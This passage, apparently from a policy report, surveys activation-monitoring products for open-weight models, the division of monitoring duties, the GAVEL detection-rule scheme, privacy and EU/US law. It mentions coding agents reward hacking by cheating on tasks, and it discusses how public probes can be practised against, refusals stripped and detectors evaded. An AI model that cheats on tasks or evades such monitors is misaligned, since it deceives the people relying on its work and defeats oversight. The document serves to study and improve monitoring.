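There are more monitoring products than reports of anyone using them:

| Organisation | What it does or offers | Evidence of use on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probes on its own agents inside the company | Yes, as the developer |
| Anthropic | Probe and text classifier for Claude | Yes, in a month-long shadow deployment as the developer |
| Reflection AI | Iris Cyber Probe for Beam | Published tests, and plans for its own API |
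| Rakuten | Detector for personal data, built with Goodfire | Yes, as a deployer |
| Goodfire and Baseten | Goodfire's monitors, on sale through Baseten since October 2026 | No named customer |
| IBM | vLLM Hook, free to download | One named user, for an unstated purpose |

Rakuten is the strongest example of activation monitoring in practice, and the podcast notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* list its use as a production deployment. Goodfire named two other early partners, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, but both test AI systems professionally, so they aren't typical deployers.

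Baseten's hosting business has large customers, including Canva, Coinbase, Datadog and HubSpot, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. None of these four appears to have said publicly that it uses Goodfire's monitors.

IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* mentions several businesses that use vLLM Hook and names one, the startup KRNEL. In the article's example, a hypothetical bank's assistant recommends a rival's product 1% of the time, and the bank's engineers use the tool to find and correct the parts of the model that cause the error. This is debugging, and the article gives no example of a company using the tool to catch misuse.

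Base Labs, Baseten's research group, formed a safety partnership with Hugging Face and Goodfire in September 2026. Its plans are mostly about changing models before anyone serves them. Base Labs' *Our research agenda* proposes a "safety stack" to deal with problems such as trigger words and censorship, because many organisations don't trust open models enough to use them. Base Labs' *A note from the lab* promises to publish all the group's work. If that includes the partnership's work, outsiders will be able to check some of the results, but the promise doesn't bind Goodfire.

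At least one other inference provider, Fireworks AI, can read Kimi K3's activations. It applied the Jacobian lens to K3 and Qwen3.5-9B to identify, before the models produced any text, which words they were likely to use. This was a demonstration, not a monitoring service, but it suggests that a provider's engineers can handle K3's unusual architecture.

### Surveys and independent tests

No survey of enterprise practice appears to cover activation monitoring. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

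Enterprise vendors are still comparing other kinds of monitor. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, compares its guardrails with a newer product called Jev on safety, cost and speed. The article presents language-model judges as the flexible option. A company that already has such a judge will want evidence that a probe would do better.

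Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have tested the monitors it sells, and nobody outside Reflection AI appears to have tested Iris. A buyer should therefore ask for a trial on its own logs, with some harmful conversations the seller has never seen.

The market also depends heavily on one small company, Goodfire. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, deployers of open-weight models might have to get their monitors from a company with competing models.

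### Four ways to divide the work

| Who supplies the monitor | Data | Skill | Access to activations | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own logs, with few examples of serious misuse | Often missing | Only if it runs the engine | Strong for harm to its own business |
| Inference provider | Many customers' traffic, if contracts allow | Serving engineers, but few policy specialists | Full | Mixed, since monitoring can put customers off |
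| Model developer | Red-teaming data, little outside traffic | Strongest | None on other people's machines | Reputation, and its own API |
| Community | Shared texts and rules | Researchers and volunteers | None | Depends on who contributes |

A deployer has the best reason to build a probe when the model's misbehaviour costs it money. Reward hacking is a good example, because a company whose coding agent cheats on a task gets a useless result. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking from simple synthetic code examples, using a method called difference in means:

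*w* = average activation on cheating examples − average activation on honest ones

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), *w* is (2, −1). To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Goodfire reports that its probes also detected cheating that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. These results come from a seller, but a self-hoster could try the basic method in a few days.

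Organisations have much less incentive to monitor a model when its misuse harms strangers. A shop whose chatbot helps someone write malware may face some embarrassment, but the people attacked with the malware suffer most of the harm.

### Should whoever runs the compute be responsible?

Dan Balsam of Goodfire argues that whoever runs the compute is responsible for monitoring. Goodfire sells monitors to companies that run compute, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument still has a good deal in its favour.

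Only the operator of the engine can read the activations and stop an answer. For the largest models, the operator is usually an inference provider, since few customers could afford the hardware. A provider can also spread the cost of one probe over thousands of customers and notice when several accounts, perhaps at different companies, are carrying out parts of the same attack.

But a provider often doesn't know why a customer is doing something, such as scanning a network. The provider could adjust the threshold for each customer based on the business it declares, although attackers can lie about theirs.

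Competition is a bigger difficulty. Many inference providers offer the same models, so a user blocked by one can quickly move to another. The provider that monitors then pays for the probe and loses some honest customers to false alarms, while the misuse continues elsewhere. Monitoring would work better if all the large providers did it, which probably requires a shared standard or a law.

Balsam's principle is also less clear when a deployer rents GPUs. The cloud company owns the machines, but the deployer controls the engine and the cloud company has no ordinary way to see the activations. If the principle assigns responsibility to whoever controls the engine, a three-person startup with one rented GPU has the same responsibility as Baseten. A sensible rule would account for size and risk.

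The developer shares responsibility with whoever runs the compute, because it decided to release the weights and usually knows the most about what the model can do. It can't watch other people's servers, but it could make monitoring much easier for the organisations that run them.

The most workable division is for providers to monitor for a few kinds of severely harmful request that almost no customer has a legitimate reason to make, such as requests for help with nerve agents. Deployers would monitor for anything that depends on context, and those that don't control the inference engine could ask their provider to run a custom probe.

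### Probes that come with the weights

Developers could publish a probe alongside each model. Reflection's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* describes plans to build classifiers and linear probes and release them with guidance for inference providers and the open-source community. Reflection also wants such monitors for its own API, so it would do much of the work anyway.

This would save everyone else the labelling, but its reach would be limited at first because Beam is not among the leading open models. According to FutureSearch, Beam ranks 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. For wider reach, the developers of the most popular models would have to do the same.

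A published probe has to work on servers that the developer has never seen, and rounding differences between set-ups change the activations slightly. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes, each on one combination of batch size and numerical precision, and tested them on the others. The probes were stable overall, but between two and nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the accuracy figures suggested. For example, if 12 correct verdicts in 1,000 become wrong and 8 wrong ones become correct, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points although 20 verdicts have changed. The changes went equally in both directions and left the probes' ranking of cases intact, so they are a minor obstacle when a probe selects cases for review, but matter more when a user's account depends on one borderline score.

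Fine-tuning is a more serious problem, because it often weakens a probe and many customers run fine-tuned models. A developer should therefore publish its policy and labelled conversations too, so that others can retrain the probe. But a million examples of harmful requests and answers could help attackers, and publishing the probe lets them practise against it offline.

OpenAI has already released a text monitor with open weights. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy with each request, so a deployer can change the rules without training anything. OpenAI reports that they outperformed GPT-5 Thinking in a test that gave the models several policies at once and required every verdict to be right. A text monitor is also easier for a developer to support than a probe, because it isn't tied to one model.

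### Shared detection rules

Security teams already share rules for detecting attacks. Snort applies such rules to network traffic, and YARA applies them to files. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing rules that apply to activations. Researchers presented it at Black Hat, a large security conference, in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes it as still a research project.

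GAVEL divides behaviour into "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or discussing tax. A rule combines them with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a scam in which the model impersonates a tax authority is simply:

threatening AND taxation

Contributors share the rules and example texts for each element. Each operator then runs the texts through its own model and trains a detector on the activations. The researchers used about 300 examples per element. They told the model to think about the element while revising each example, which produced clearer activations than giving it the text alone did.

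Requiring several elements together can greatly reduce false alarms. GAVEL's rule for shopping scams requires personal information, payment tools and at least one of seven instructions, such as telling the user to click or buy something. Suppose the detector wrongly reports each element in 5% of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly reports at least one of the seven instructions is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, so the chance that the whole rule fires is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.08%. Requiring several elements also lowers recall. If the detector finds personal information in 90% of real scams and payment tools in 90%, the rule can catch at most about 81%.

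The rule also matches an honest shop asking a customer to enter a card number, so a retailer would have to rewrite it. In the researchers' test, the rule flagged almost none of the related harmless conversations, but GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations.

GAVEL, running on Mistral-7B, averaged an AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse, with a false-positive rate below 1%. An ordinary activation classifier averaged 0.97 with 7% false positives, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's text classifier, averaged 0.87 with 3%. GPT-4, prompted with what to look for, did as well as GAVEL on plain examples. When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted the harmful parts with harmless chat, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% on conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might detect more of the diluted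 cases.

GAVEL did less well on general conversations, flagging 0.8% of one set of harmless dialogues and 8.8% of another. At the higher rate, a million harmless sessions would produce 88,000 false alarms. Long agent sessions could have an even higher rate, because the researchers usually let a rule match elements from anywhere in the conversation. For example, an agent that helps with a tax form and later with an angry letter could trigger the tax-scam rule.

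The comparison with Snort and YARA is also imperfect because a GAVEL rule depends on a detector that each operator trains separately, whereas a YARA rule gives the same result on every computer. One company's detector for threats may miss cases that another's finds, so every operator still has to test the rules and set its own thresholds. Attackers can also read public rules, and the researchers say that attacks designed to avoid particular elements are a subject for future work.

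Even so, this is the only one of the four approaches in which most of the shared work can be reused on a different model. The same texts and rules worked on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and English examples worked almost as well on Spanish and Mandarin conversations. The code and datasets are public, and the tests ran on a single workstation GPU, so a small deployer could repeat them. To run GAVEL on a production server, the deployer would need a tool that captures attention outputs, which GAVEL uses instead of the residual stream. Undercurrent and DMI are the most likely candidates among the tools compared earlier.

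### People who run the model privately

All four approaches fail if the person misusing the model also controls the engine. That person can refuse to install a probe, delete one that came with the weights or ignore the community's rules, and their traffic never reaches a provider's monitor. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify open-weight models and use them without oversight.

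The only safeguards included in a downloaded model are those built into its weights, and users can often remove them. Hugging Face hosts many models whose refusals have been stripped out. Hardware requirements give some protection for now. Someone who wants to misuse Kimi K3 privately needs at least eight high-end GPUs, while an 8-billion-parameter model runs on one. Monitoring by providers is therefore most valuable for the largest models, at least until smaller ones match their capabilities.

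### Privacy

A company that deletes users' text but keeps the activations has not made the data anonymous, because a natural language autoencoder can often recover the general theme of the text from them. Activations from a conversation about someone's illness should therefore have the same protection as the conversation.

A probe's scores take up little space, but they can be just as sensitive. When misuse is rare, most of the people a probe flags are innocent, and a log of its alerts records them as possible criminals. The operator should restrict access to the log, delete old entries and never treat one score as proof.

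A provider can score activations in memory and discard them immediately, so a probe alone can be compatible with a promise to keep no customer data. A cascade is harder to reconcile with that promise if people review the alerts, because the reviewers need to read the flagged text. Customers should know this before they sign up, especially if they chose an open-weight model for privacy. They should also ask what else the provider does with their data. According to Base Labs' agenda, Baseten sees the full range of tasks people use models for and could build benchmarks from this information.

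### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law requiring deployers to read activations. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person, limits how they can do it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are personal data, and a misuse score linked to an account probably is too.

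An operator in the EU therefore needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell users about it and may keep the data only as long as necessary. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Briefly pausing an answer is unlikely to have such effects, but automatically cutting someone off from an essential service might. An inference provider normally handles its customers' data only on their instructions. If it monitors for its own purposes, it takes on more of the legal responsibility.

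The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring monitoring, but mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight, monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers could meet much of this with a text log and a trained reviewer, without using a probe. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

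The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would pass that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. These duties give developers a reason to ship monitors, though the Act doesn't specifically require them to.

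In the United States, the clearest duties to detect harm come from state laws on companion chatbots. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing such content and referring at-risk users to crisis services. An operator could use a probe, a text monitor or both. California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks, applies to developers of frontier models, not ordinary deployers.

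Monitoring can also give an operator new duties. Under federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A), online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. An inference provider covered by that law would need people ready to handle such reports before it turned on a monitor that might find the material.
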